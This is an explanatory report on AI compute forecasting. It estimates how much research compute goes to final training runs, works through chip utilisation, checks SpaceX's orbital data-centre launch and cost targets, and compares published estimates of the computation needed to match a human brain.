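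Most of an AI company's research compute goes to work other than training the models it releases. Researchers test ideas on small models, generate synthetic training data, and train models that are never released. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates the share that went to final training runs at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated how many operations went into each model these two companies released, converted those into chip-hours and then into dollars, and divided the result by the disclosed spending. It matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, since companies pay for training before a release.

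| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Epoch AI could only narrow that model's training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ in size, country and business, and final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending at all three.

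These percentages cover all of a company's final runs in the period, so a single run gets less. They also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a large final run does, because researchers wait between jobs and fix failures.

Figures for Meta give a rough idea of how much of a company's chip stock goes into one training run. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. At the end of 2024, Meta's AI division had the equivalent of about 248,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 124,000 to 480,000. The run used about 13 per cent of the division's chips, or between 7 and 26 per cent across that interval, even though Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training such models.

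A growing fleet doesn't guarantee growing training runs either. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5, released in February, even though OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled over the same year. A forecaster who had projected GPT-5's training compute from the growth in chips would probably have got the direction wrong. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had gained more from extra work on the later stages of training, using a smaller underlying model, and expected the next generation to use more compute again.

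### Utilisation

A rented or purchased chip still performs fewer operations than its rating allows. Utilisation is the fraction it achieves:

utilisation = operations the job required / (number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds)

The numerator includes only the operations that the model's arithmetic needs. The time a chip spends repeating a calculation to save memory, or waiting for data from another chip, adds to the denominator but not the numerator. Epoch AI's user estimates don't adjust for this, since they count all the chips a developer has available, busy or not.

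DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives enough data to calculate how much computation each chip delivered during training. The model used 37 billion adjustable numbers to process each word fragment, and the main training stage used 14.8 trillion fragments. At six operations per number per fragment, that is about 3.3e24 FLOP. This stage took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. Dividing the operations by the time gives about 343 trillion operations a second per chip.

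That is 35 per cent of the chip's dense 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of its dense 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit, so the lower percentage more fairly measures how well it used the hardware. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43 per cent of the dense 16-bit peak for its largest model on up to 16,384 H100s. Against the 8-bit peak used for H100-equivalents, the same speeds are about 19 to 22 per cent.

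In its calculations about MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the main training stage, mostly relative to the dense 16-bit peak. It assumed a lower range for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because much of that work is inference. The article gives this lower range as 5 to 20 per cent in its main text and 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix. These assumptions also affect the spending shares, because halving the assumed utilisation doubles a run's estimated chip-hours and cost.

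### One large run compared with the whole stock

The deductions can now go into one calculation. If all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 ran at their dense 8-bit peak for a year, they would perform

20 million × 1.979e15 × 3.15e7 seconds = 1.25e30 FLOP

The comparison is a single large run at a developer of OpenAI's size. It uses the following values, and the last column shows how much each one reduces the total.

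| Deduction | Value | Source of the value | Reduces the total by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at one developer | 1.74 million of 20 million | Epoch AI's estimate | 11.5 |
| Share for research | One half | Epoch AI, from reported figures | 2 |
| Share of research chips on one run | One fifth | Chosen for illustration | 5 |
| Length of the run | 100 days | Chosen for illustration | 3.65 |
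| Utilisation of the dense 8-bit peak | 35% | Chosen for illustration | 2.9 |

The developer assigns 174,000 H100-equivalents to the run, and

174,000 × 1.979e15 × 0.35 × 8.64e6 seconds = 1.04e27 FLOP

If the whole stock ran at full speed for a year, it would perform about 1,200 times as many operations. The time between sale and use doesn't need its own row, because the 1.74 million chips are already running.

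None of the three illustrative values is especially pessimistic. Using a fifth of the research chips for 100 days takes 5.5 per cent of a year's research compute. OpenAI used 9.6 per cent for all its final runs in 2024, which would be enough for one such run and most of another. The 174,000 H100-equivalents would also fit on one site, since Project Rainier's Indiana campus held more than twice as many. The 35 per cent utilisation is generous, because it would be ordinary against a 16-bit peak but here applies to the 8-bit peak, where DeepSeek's and Meta's reports imply about 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the run would perform 6e26 FLOP and the gap would be about 2,100. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, but developers of closed models publish so little that there may have been larger runs.

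A forecaster can convert the gap into years with the crossing formula. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the AI chips sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If the developer's share and all the other deductions stay the same, a 1,200-fold gap takes

log(1,200) / log(3.3) = 5.9 years

or between five and seven years across the interval. On these assumptions, a forecaster who treats the world's entire stock as one training run makes the computation available about six years too early.

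The trend includes the surge that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next chips. At 2.5-fold a year, closing the same gap would take 7.7 years. Both rates describe sales, and the stock grows at the same rate only after sales have grown steadily for some time. The stock roughly tripled in 2025.

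### Developers can move chips around

Developers can change these shares. If a developer believed that one enormous run would produce AGI, it could stop serving customers, cancel its experiments and put every chip on that run. For the developer in the example, this would make the run ten times as large and reduce the gap from 1,200 to 120. At 3.3-fold growth, the remaining wait would be about four years instead of six. OpenAI would give up a lot by doing this, because revenue from its customers helps pay for its chips, and its experiments help it work out what to put into a large run.

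Developers are also getting a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, growing faster than the world's. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies together start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five.

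In a strong but imaginable version of the reply, the developer makes both moves. It doubles its share of the world's chips, gives 80 per cent of them to research instead of half, and puts half of the research chips on one run instead of a fifth. The run becomes eight times as large, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 150, which takes 4.2 years to close at 3.3-fold annual growth and 5.5 years at 2.5-fold. These changes shorten the delay by roughly two years.

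A developer's share can't grow indefinitely. If its compute grew fourfold a year, the developer in the example would need 5.1 years to close the 1,200-fold gap without reassigning anything. But if the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the developer would by then hold about 96 per cent of it. Once the leading companies have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth from then on would require more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A developer that used every chip in the world on one run would still face the deductions for utilisation and the 100-day limit, which together come to a factor of ten, or about two years of fourfold annual growth. It could train for longer,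 but it would then finish the run with methods chosen a year earlier.

The gap matters only to forecasters who compare a whole stock of chips with the computation required for a training run. It doesn't set a minimum wait for AGI. If 1e27 FLOP turned out to be enough for AGI, the developer in the example could perform that much computation with the chips it had at the end of 2025.

### Premise 3 in the constructed claim

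SpaceX rents out part of its computing capacity on the ground, which is a reason to doubt that a satellite fleet would serve only one purpose. By mid-2026 its Memphis data centres held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It had rented about 280,000 of them (Colossus 1) to Anthropic and agreed to rent a similar amount to Google from October. It also had a smaller deal with Reflection AI. These deals leave at most 60 per cent for SpaceX's own AI developer.

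With late-2025 chips, the 100 GW fleet came to 94.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 190 million brains. Suppose SpaceX keeps 60 per cent of that for its own developer, uses half of that share for research and achieves 35 per cent utilisation. That leaves research with the equivalent of about 20 million brains, before subtracting chips that fail in orbit. This figure is probably still too high, because running models usually achieves lower utilisation than training them.

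Over 100 days, a training run on a fifth of those research chips would perform about 3.4e28 FLOP, while the whole fleet at its rated speed would perform 1.6e30. Newer chips such as Rubin would make both figures nearly four times as high, so the ratio would stay the same. The training figure also requires satellites that can train large models together, and Forethought's researchers doubt that early orbital data centres could do this. Premise 3 should therefore name the developer, the share of the fleet it controls and how it will use that share.

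## Testing build schedules and launch rates

Premise 1 of the constructed claim puts 100 GW of working AI satellites in orbit by the end of 2030. In early December 2026 SpaceX had yet to launch any of its Starmind satellites. Five steps test a schedule of this kind, and they work equally well for rockets, data centres and chip factories:

1. For each stage, write down the highest rate anyone has achieved beside the rate somebody has announced.
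2. Multiply the stages together. For satellites, launches a year times tonnes per launch times kilowatts per tonne gives the power added each year, and dividing by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips.
3. Find the slowest stage, because it limits all the others.
4. Work out how fast the slowest stage has to grow, and compare that with growth the same company or industry has managed before.
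5. Recalculate the announced total from its own parts.

### Starship's record and SpaceX's targets

SpaceX intends to launch the satellites on Starship. A booster called Super Heavy lifts an upper stage called the Ship, and the company plans to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again. Starship had made 11 test flights by early 2026 and 15 by mid-November. It first reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 Starlink V3 communications satellites there, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). The next flight released another 26, and on 14 November the tower caught a Ship for the first time.

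SpaceX lost the booster on that flight after a low-fuel alarm cut short its return burn, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. SpaceX had caught boosters three times before, but it has never caught both stages in one mission. As IBTimes UK points out, routine operation also depends on inspection, refurbishment and repeat launches, which a single catch can't demonstrate.

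The targets are far above this record. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reports that SpaceX aims for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, or nearly 11,000 a year. SpaceX's prospectus gives design targets of 100 tonnes to orbit for the current reusable version and potentially 200 for the next, according to *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an analysis of orbital data centre costs.

| Stage | Achieved by late 2026 | Announced |
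|---|---|---|
| Starship launches a year | 4 | Nearly 11,000 by 2030 |
| Payload per launch | About 50 tonnes | 100 tonnes, later 200 |
| Computing power per tonne of satellite | At most 12 kW | 70 kW |
| Starmind satellites | None | Thousands, starting in late 2027 at the earliest |

Two of the achieved figures are rough. The payload figure assumes a Starlink V3 satellite weighs two tonnes, which a commenter on Forethought's study inferred from a SpaceX filing. The 12 kW figure comes from Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite that carried one H100 into orbit in 2025. The chip draws at most 700 watts, or about 12 kW per tonne of satellite. Larger satellites should do better because they need less structure per chip.

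### From launches to gigawatts

The next table multiplies payload by power per tonne. The last column applies the result to 145 launches a year, which is the most the US Federal Aviation Administration has approved at Starship's launch sites, according to Forethought.

| Payload | Power per tonne | Power per launch | Launches for 100 GW | Added by 145 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 t | 100 kW | 20 MW | 5,000 | 2.9 GW |
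| 200 t | 70 kW | 14 MW | 7,100 | 2.0 GW |
| 100 t | 70 kW | 7 MW | 14,300 | 1.0 GW |
| 150 t | 24 kW | 3.65 MW | 27,400 | 0.5 GW |
| 100 t | 24 kW | 2.4 MW | 41,400 | 0.35 GW |

The top row uses the plan's February 2026 figures, and the next two use SpaceX's current 70 kW. Forethought's launch scenarios imply about 24 kW per tonne. *The $200/kg Threshold* gets nearly the same figure by adding up the weight of computers, solar arrays, radiators, shielding and spares. Its reference design weighs 41.4 tonnes per megawatt, within a range of 21 to 78, and even the lightest design provides only 47 kW per tonne.

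The weight of Nvidia's GB300 rack is a reason to doubt the figure of 70 kW per tonne. The rack weighs about 1,580 kg and draws up to 142 kW, which is 90 kW per tonne for the computers alone. A satellite carrying it at 70 kW per tonne would have only about a fifth of its weight left for solar panels, radiators and everything else, so SpaceX needs a much lighter rack. Wall reports that the rack Nvidia has designed with SpaceX takes up a third of the space of the ground version, but he doesn't give its weight.

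The number of satellites also needs checking. Each is to supply 120 kW on average, so 100 GW would take about 833,000 of them. Mint's *Explained* reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has approved up to one million. *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*, from the Finnish electronics site ETN, adds that SpaceX has until November 2040 to put the whole constellation in orbit, and that Musk expects large-scale production in 2028 or 2029. For the constructed claim to hold, SpaceX would need about five-sixths of the approved maximum in orbit ten years before the deadline.

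The approved launch rate is currently the tightest limit, allowing less than 3 GW a year in every row of the table. But regulators can raise it, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that it won't block orbital data centres, because the current US administration favours commercial spaceflight. The number of launches SpaceX can physically carry out is harder to change.

### How fast launches would have to grow

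As a precedent, Forethought cites Falcon 9 "production" that rose from about 25 rockets in 2020 to 165 in 2025. These figures look like launch counts, because SpaceX made 165 orbital flights in 2025, all on Falcon 9, and it flies most boosters many times. But it builds a new upper stage for each flight, so the launch count is a fair guide to how many upper stages it made.

If the figures count launches, launches grew 6.6-fold in five years, or 46 per cent a year. To go from 165 in 2025 to 11,000 in 2030, they would have to grow 2.3-fold a year. If the starting point is Starship's own four flights in 2026, launches would have to grow 7.2-fold a year to reach 11,000 by 2030.

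If Starship did keep up that pace, it would fly about 12,700 times from 2027 to 2030. With 100 tonnes of AI satellites on every flight and 70 kW per tonne, those launches would carry 89 GW. SpaceX's own targets therefore add up to roughly the constructed claim's 100 GW, if SpaceX meets all of them on time and uses Starship for nothing else.

### Forethought's slow and fast cases

In May 2026 Forethought published two scenarios for how quickly orbital computing could grow. In the slow one, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030 after many setbacks. Three factories have produced 18 ships by 2031, and each needs six days between flights, so the number of launches that year is

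18 × 365 / 6 = 1,095

These launches carry about 4 GW into orbit during 2031. Forethought compares this with forecasts of perhaps 100 GW of data centre construction on the ground by 2030.

Even the "slow" case assumes faster reuse than any rocket has achieved so far. SpaceX's shortest turnaround for a Falcon is nine days. At that pace the 18 ships would make 730 flights and carry 2.7 GW. The scenario also has each ship fly 61 times in one year, while the most-used Falcon has been reused 33 times in its whole life. If each ship wore out after 33 flights, the total would fall to 594 launches and 2.2 GW. The slow case in effect assumes that Starship starts from Falcon's 2025 launch rate and repeats Falcon's 6.6-fold growth, which would give 1,089 launches in 2030.

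A reader of Forethought's newsletter called the study "far too optimistic" and objected that even the conservative scenario has three flights a day. The reader put the chance of daily Starship launches by 2032 below 5 per cent, and gave the same odds for a launch price of $100 per kilogram. The comment includes no calculation to support either estimate.

In the fast case, Starship deploys Starlink V3 satellites in 2026 and becomes rapidly reusable by 2027. SpaceX has at least 48 ships by early 2028, launches each about once a day, and makes more than 10,000 flights in a year. Up to 100 GW is operating by the end of 2030. At 3.65 MW per launch, 10,000 flights carry 36.5 GW, so reaching 100 GW would take nearly three consecutive years at that rate.

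Starship met the first condition when it put V3 satellites into orbit in September 2026. The later conditions are much harder. One commenter on Forethought's study thought that 10,000 launches by 2028 left no room for development problems, slow expansion or even bad weather. The commenter also mentioned SpaceX's rival Blue Origin, which recently lost its only launch pad and which the industry expects to need a full year to recover. SpaceX has more than one site, but it could still lose much of 2028 to a single accident.

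### What launch would have to cost

A company has little reason to put 100 GW of chips in orbit if they would be cheaper to run on the ground. Forethought's cost model estimates what 1 GW costs over five years, after which the satellites need replacing. It spreads the cost of the non-computing part of a ground data centre over 20 years. Every total includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware, and the last column shows the cost without it.

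| Data centre | Cost per GW over five years | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
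| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

The three orbital totals differ mainly because they assume different launch prices, though the cheaper cases also assume lighter equipment. Solar power in orbit costs less than off-grid solar power on the ground if the launch price is below $250 per kilogram, and the whole data centre breaks even at about $100. Forethought puts the present price at roughly $1,500.

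Reuse is supposed to close that gap. In this model, a Starship costs about $90 million to build. If both stages fly ten times, each flight carries $9 million of the building cost plus $5 million for operations, and $14 million divided by 150 tonnes is $93 per kilogram. If only the booster flies ten times and each flight uses a new Ship, the result is $228 per kilogram. Reaching the break-even price therefore depends on recovering and reflying the Ship. By late 2026, SpaceX had caught a Ship once and had never reflown one.

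Google forecasts launch prices from past experience for Project Suncatcher, its plan to fly its own AI chips on satellites. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* says that launch prices may fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. The underlying paper, which Google revised in June 2026, assumes that prices fall by about 20 per cent each time the total mass launched doubles. *The $200/kg Threshold* explains that reaching $200 per kilogram this way requires launching another 370,000 tonnes, or about 180 launches of 200 tonnes every year for a decade. Even if all of that mass were AI satellites, their total power would be only 26 GW at SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per tonne, or 9 GW at 24 kW per tonne.

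Google's threshold is also easier to meet than break-even because it compares launch costs only with a ground data centre's electricity costs. *The $200/kg Threshold* estimates that orbital data centres would need launch costs of roughly $50 to $150 per kilogram to compete widely with those on Earth. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a technical study, concludes that orbital data centres are not a general replacement for ground facilities under its baseline assumptions. They could become one only if satellites were light, long-lived and well used, and construction and launch were very cheap.

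Musk expected orbit to be the cheapest place for AI within about three years. Forethought thinks three to five years is possible if Starship's development stays on track. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) puts cost parity with the ground in the late 2030s, though some orbital data centres could be viable sooner. A forecaster can reasonably choose among these dates, but Forethought suggests that SpaceX might also build at a loss to secure the market before competitors have comparable rockets.

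### Chips that fail in orbit

On the ground, a technician replaces a chip that fails. In orbit the chip stays dead, and the solar panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought assumes that satellites lose 9 per cent of their computing power a year. After five years the remaining share is

0.91^5 = 0.62

or 62 per cent. The cost model covers this by adding 38 per cent to the cost of everything except the chips.

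The 9 per cent comes from Meta's report on Llama 3, but it doesn't follow from the numbers Forethought quotes. Forethought cites 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, which is a failure rate of 2.6 per cent over that period, or 17 per cent a year. At that rate, only about 39 per cent of the computing power would be left after five years. Meta's report calls the 419 unexpected interruptions, 54 of which were software bugs. It attributes 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. These 220 alone give 9 per cent a year, which is probably how Forethought got its figure.

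Neither rate was measured in space. An interruption on the ground doesn't always mean that a chip is permanently lost, so 9 per cent may be too high. It may also be too low, because radiation and temperature changes could make chips fail faster in orbit. The commenter who doubted the launch rate also thought it generous to assume that they don't. Whole satellites can fail as well. The study's author, replying to Forethought's readers, estimated that about 1.1 per cent of one generation of Starlink satellites had failed after three years of a five-year life.

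### Links between satellites

A satellite fleet should count towards a training forecast only if it has enough bandwidth for thousands of chips to exchange results at every training step. *The $200/kg Threshold* says that Google's clusters on the ground need hundreds of gigabits a second for each chip, while commercial long-range links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second in total.

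SpaceX plans to do better by grouping its satellites. ETN describes clusters of about ten with an internal capacity of 10 terabits a second, or about 14 gigabits a second per chip if each satellite carries 72 chips. Google wants to fly its satellites only hundreds of metres apart and has reached 800 gigabits a second in each direction in a bench test. Starcloud proposes docking modules of about 40 MW to a single structure, which would avoid the problem, but nobody has assembled anything like it in space.

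Running a finished model is easier to spread across satellites than training one, because each request is independent. A forecaster can therefore count early orbital capacity when estimating how many copies of a model could run, but needs evidence of much faster links before counting it toward a training run.

### A forecast of 5 GW by 2028

The last step of the procedure needs no knowledge of rockets. In November 2026 Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, forecast that SpaceX could have 5 GW of AI computing in orbit by 2028. EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026) compared the total with its parts. Pu expected about 10,000 racks averaging 280 kW each, and

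10,000 × 280 kW = 2.8 GW

Even at the peak power he gave, 350 to 400 kW, the racks would total only 3.5 to 4 GW.

The launch rates don't match either. Pu expected two Starship launches a week in the second half of 2027. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per tonne, a full year at that rate would carry 0.7 GW with 100-tonne payloads or 1.5 GW with 200-tonne payloads. Putting up 5 GW in 2028 alone would take about 14 launches a week at 100 tonnes each. Forethought's fast case, at 10,000 launches a year or about 190 a week, is much further from the rate Pu expected.

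Pu's rack count may be more useful than his gigawatt figure. At 72 Rubin chips per rack, 10,000 racks hold 720,000 chips however much power they draw. If each satellite carries one rack and supplies 120 kW, the average on SpaceX's Starmind page, 10,000 satellites would supply only 1.2 GW. According to EconoTimes, the research newsletter FUNDA assumed 175 kW per satellite and considered about 1 GW in orbit by the end of 2028 an optimistic case.

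SpaceX hasn't announced a 5 GW target. In its prospectus, it warned investors that nobody had proved orbital AI computing at commercial scale, and that the timeline and required launch rate could be difficult or impossible to determine. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk, but a forecaster who cites SpaceX's targets as evidence should cite the warning too.

### Launching chips does not make them

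Launching chips into orbit does not increase the number that exist. Suppose a forecaster expects the world to have 200 million Rubin chips by the end of 2030, then adds 40 million for a 100 GW satellite fleet. If the forecast of 200 million covers all production, it already includes the 40 million in orbit, and adding them again overstates the total by a fifth.

Orbital capacity can raise the total in two ways. First, if power on the ground runs short, chips that would have sat in warehouses could run in space, so the number of running chips rises although production doesn't. Second, SpaceX intends to make its own chips in a factory it is planning with Tesla. Those chips would be new, but they belong in the forecast of chip production, and SpaceX could also install them on the ground. Forethought expects that by the time Starship can launch enough satellites, chip production may be the limit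 on orbital computing.

### Power queues on the ground

The same procedure applies to a data centre on the ground. SpaceX's argument for going to orbit is that electricity is increasingly hard to find on Earth. *The $200/kg Threshold* cites the International Energy Agency as saying that a data centre takes one to three years to build, while new grid infrastructure can take five to fifteen. In London, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, the average wait for a grid connection is seven to ten years.

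Suppose a developer applies at the end of 2026 to connect a 1 GW site in London to the grid, and announces that the site will open in 2029. The developer can construct the building while waiting for the connection, so the site can open once both are ready. The building could be ready in 2029, but an average wait would put the grid connection between 2033 and 2036. A forecaster who relied on the construction plan would count the site's computing power four to seven years too early.

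The developer might avoid the grid queue by generating its own power. xAI brought its Memphis site into operation in 122 days, and Forethought reports that it installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation there. Turbine makers now have backlogs of several years, so this route also involves a wait. Forethought doesn't consider energy a fundamental limit, because companies can combine gas, solar panels and batteries at a higher cost. A footnote to Forethought's study cited a median wait of about five years as evidence of long grid queues, but that figure was for power plants asking to connect, and Forethought has since replaced it.

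Approval may also be easier to get for orbit. Ground developers need approval at every site, and local opposition had blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. A satellite operator can get one approval and keep launching. The commenter on Forethought's launch rates drew the opposite conclusion, because a ground developer refused in one country can try another, while a company that depends on Starship effectively has only one regulator to ask.

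So far SpaceX has added data-centre capacity much faster on the ground than in orbit. Its own data centres grew from 0.6 GW to 1.7 GW in the year to September 2026, according to a company filing that EconoTimes cites, while it put no Starmind satellites in orbit. The added 1.1 GW is slightly more than 145 Starship launches would carry at 7 MW each.

### Premise 1 in the constructed claim

Replacing 100 GW with the 4 GW of Forethought's slow case makes the fleet 25 times smaller, and the satellites arrive during 2031 instead of by the end of 2030. With late-2025 chips, 4 GW is 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 7.6 million brains by the claim's estimate. The share left for SpaceX's research falls from 20 million brains to 0.8 million. Chip failures would then remove 9 per cent of the fleet each year unless SpaceX replaced the losses.

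The compute for the 100-day training run falls from 3.4e28 FLOP to about 1.4e27 FLOP, not much more than the 1e27 FLOP that a developer of OpenAI's size could already perform on the ground with its late-2025 chips.

A forecaster who still prefers 100 GW is relying on Forethought's fast case or SpaceX's targets, and should list the launch rate, payload, power per tonne and number of satellites as separate planned premises. Most of the chips that miss a launch can run on the ground instead, so cutting the fleet to 4 GW doesn't reduce the world's computing power in 2031 by the full 96 GW.

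## How much computation is assumed to be enough

Premise 4 of the constructed claim sets the speed of a human brain at 1e15 operations a second. Published figures range from about 1e12 to 1e43, mostly because they assume different amounts of biological detail. One researcher counts only the signals that pass between brain cells, while another tracks individual molecules inside them. The fidelity assumption is the level of detail that a computer supposedly has to reproduce to match a brain, and no experiment has established what that level is.

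Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives two figures for the computation needed to match a human brain. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil estimated that about 1e16 signals cross synapses, the connections between brain cells, each second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, or 1e19 calculations a second, for a full emulation. But he thought 1e16 calculations a second would be enough to do what each brain region does without copying all its parts. A forecaster can cite Kurzweil for either figure, and the choice changes the number of brains that a set of chips equals by a factor of 1,000.

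### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He wrote the resulting report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

He relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the inputs. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each brain cell, or neuron, fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated:

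1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second = 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second

1e13 to 1e15 signals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which for 1e11 neurons again totals 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits in the same range, though he is less sure of this. He expects the brain's other kinds of signalling, such as slow chemical signals, to add little because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise.

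The functional method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, put the retina at 1e9 calculations a second by assuming it detects edges and motion. The retina does more than that, and newer neural-network models of it use 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else. Moravec's figure scales up to between 1e12 and 1e15 calculations a second, and the newer models to between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s.

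Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. A network that sorts images into 1,000 categories needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up with a person, who can recognise roughly ten images a second. If the visual cortex holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, simple scaling gives only 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex does much more than sort images, and the networks make mistakes that people don't, so this figure needs a large upward adjustment of unknown size.

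The limit method combines the brain's energy supply with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the limit at about 3.5e20 erasures per joule near room temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. If every FLOP in a computer that matches the brain corresponds to at least one bit erased in the brain, the computer needs at most about 7e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is probably below the limit method's bounds, though he doesn't consider the method airtight. He only briefly discusses his fourth method, which is based on how much information brain cells can send each other, and he had not checked its estimates.

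Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. He warned that he isn't a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

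"Enough" is weaker than "equivalent", the word used in the constructed claim. In Carlsmith's analogy, someone who counts 100,000 bricks in an old bridge knows that this many can make such a bridge, but not whether 50,000 would do. If the bridge is steel, there is no clear answer to how many bricks are "equivalent" to it. Premise 4 should therefore say that 1e15 operations a second are probably enough to match one brain if the right program exists.

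### Levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set a stricter target than Carlsmith. They defined an emulation as a copy of a particular brain that is close enough to reproduce the internal causes of its behaviour. They distinguished eleven levels of detail and estimated the computing speed needed for most of them. The years in the table are the earliest in which a $1 million machine would be fast enough, assuming the price trends of 2008 continued.

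| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computer prices | Year, supercomputer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual neurons firing (spiking network) | 1e18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Currents and voltages within neurons (electrophysiology) | 1e22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 1e25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 1e26 | 2093 | 2048 |
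| States of protein complexes | 1e27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 1e30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| Single molecules | 1e43 | 2201 | 2111 |

The roadmap calculates each speed by multiplying the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. For electrophysiology, it divides the brain's neurons into 1e15 small compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second at 1,000 operations per update, which gives 1e22 operations per second. The spiking row lists 1e18, but its inputs give 1e19 (1e15 connections × 10 operations × 1,000 updates per second).

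Carlsmith's central figure is a thousand times lower than the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons, although both concern neurons that fire. The roadmap's figure includes 1,000 updates a second for every connection, whether or not anything happens there. Carlsmith counts an operation only when a signal arrives, which happens once a second or less. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to program the simulation, and people who agree about the biology can still produce estimates several factors of ten apart.

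In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants thought emulation would need a level of detail between spiking networks and concentrations of small molecules, or 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might have to track protein complexes. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, handles this uncertainty by simulating many futures. For each one, the model draws the required level of detail at random from a distribution centred near detailed electrophysiology. If emulation is feasible, the model gives a significant chance that it arrives before 2064, and it tends to arrive earlier in the futures that require less detail.

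### What the 2025 report revised

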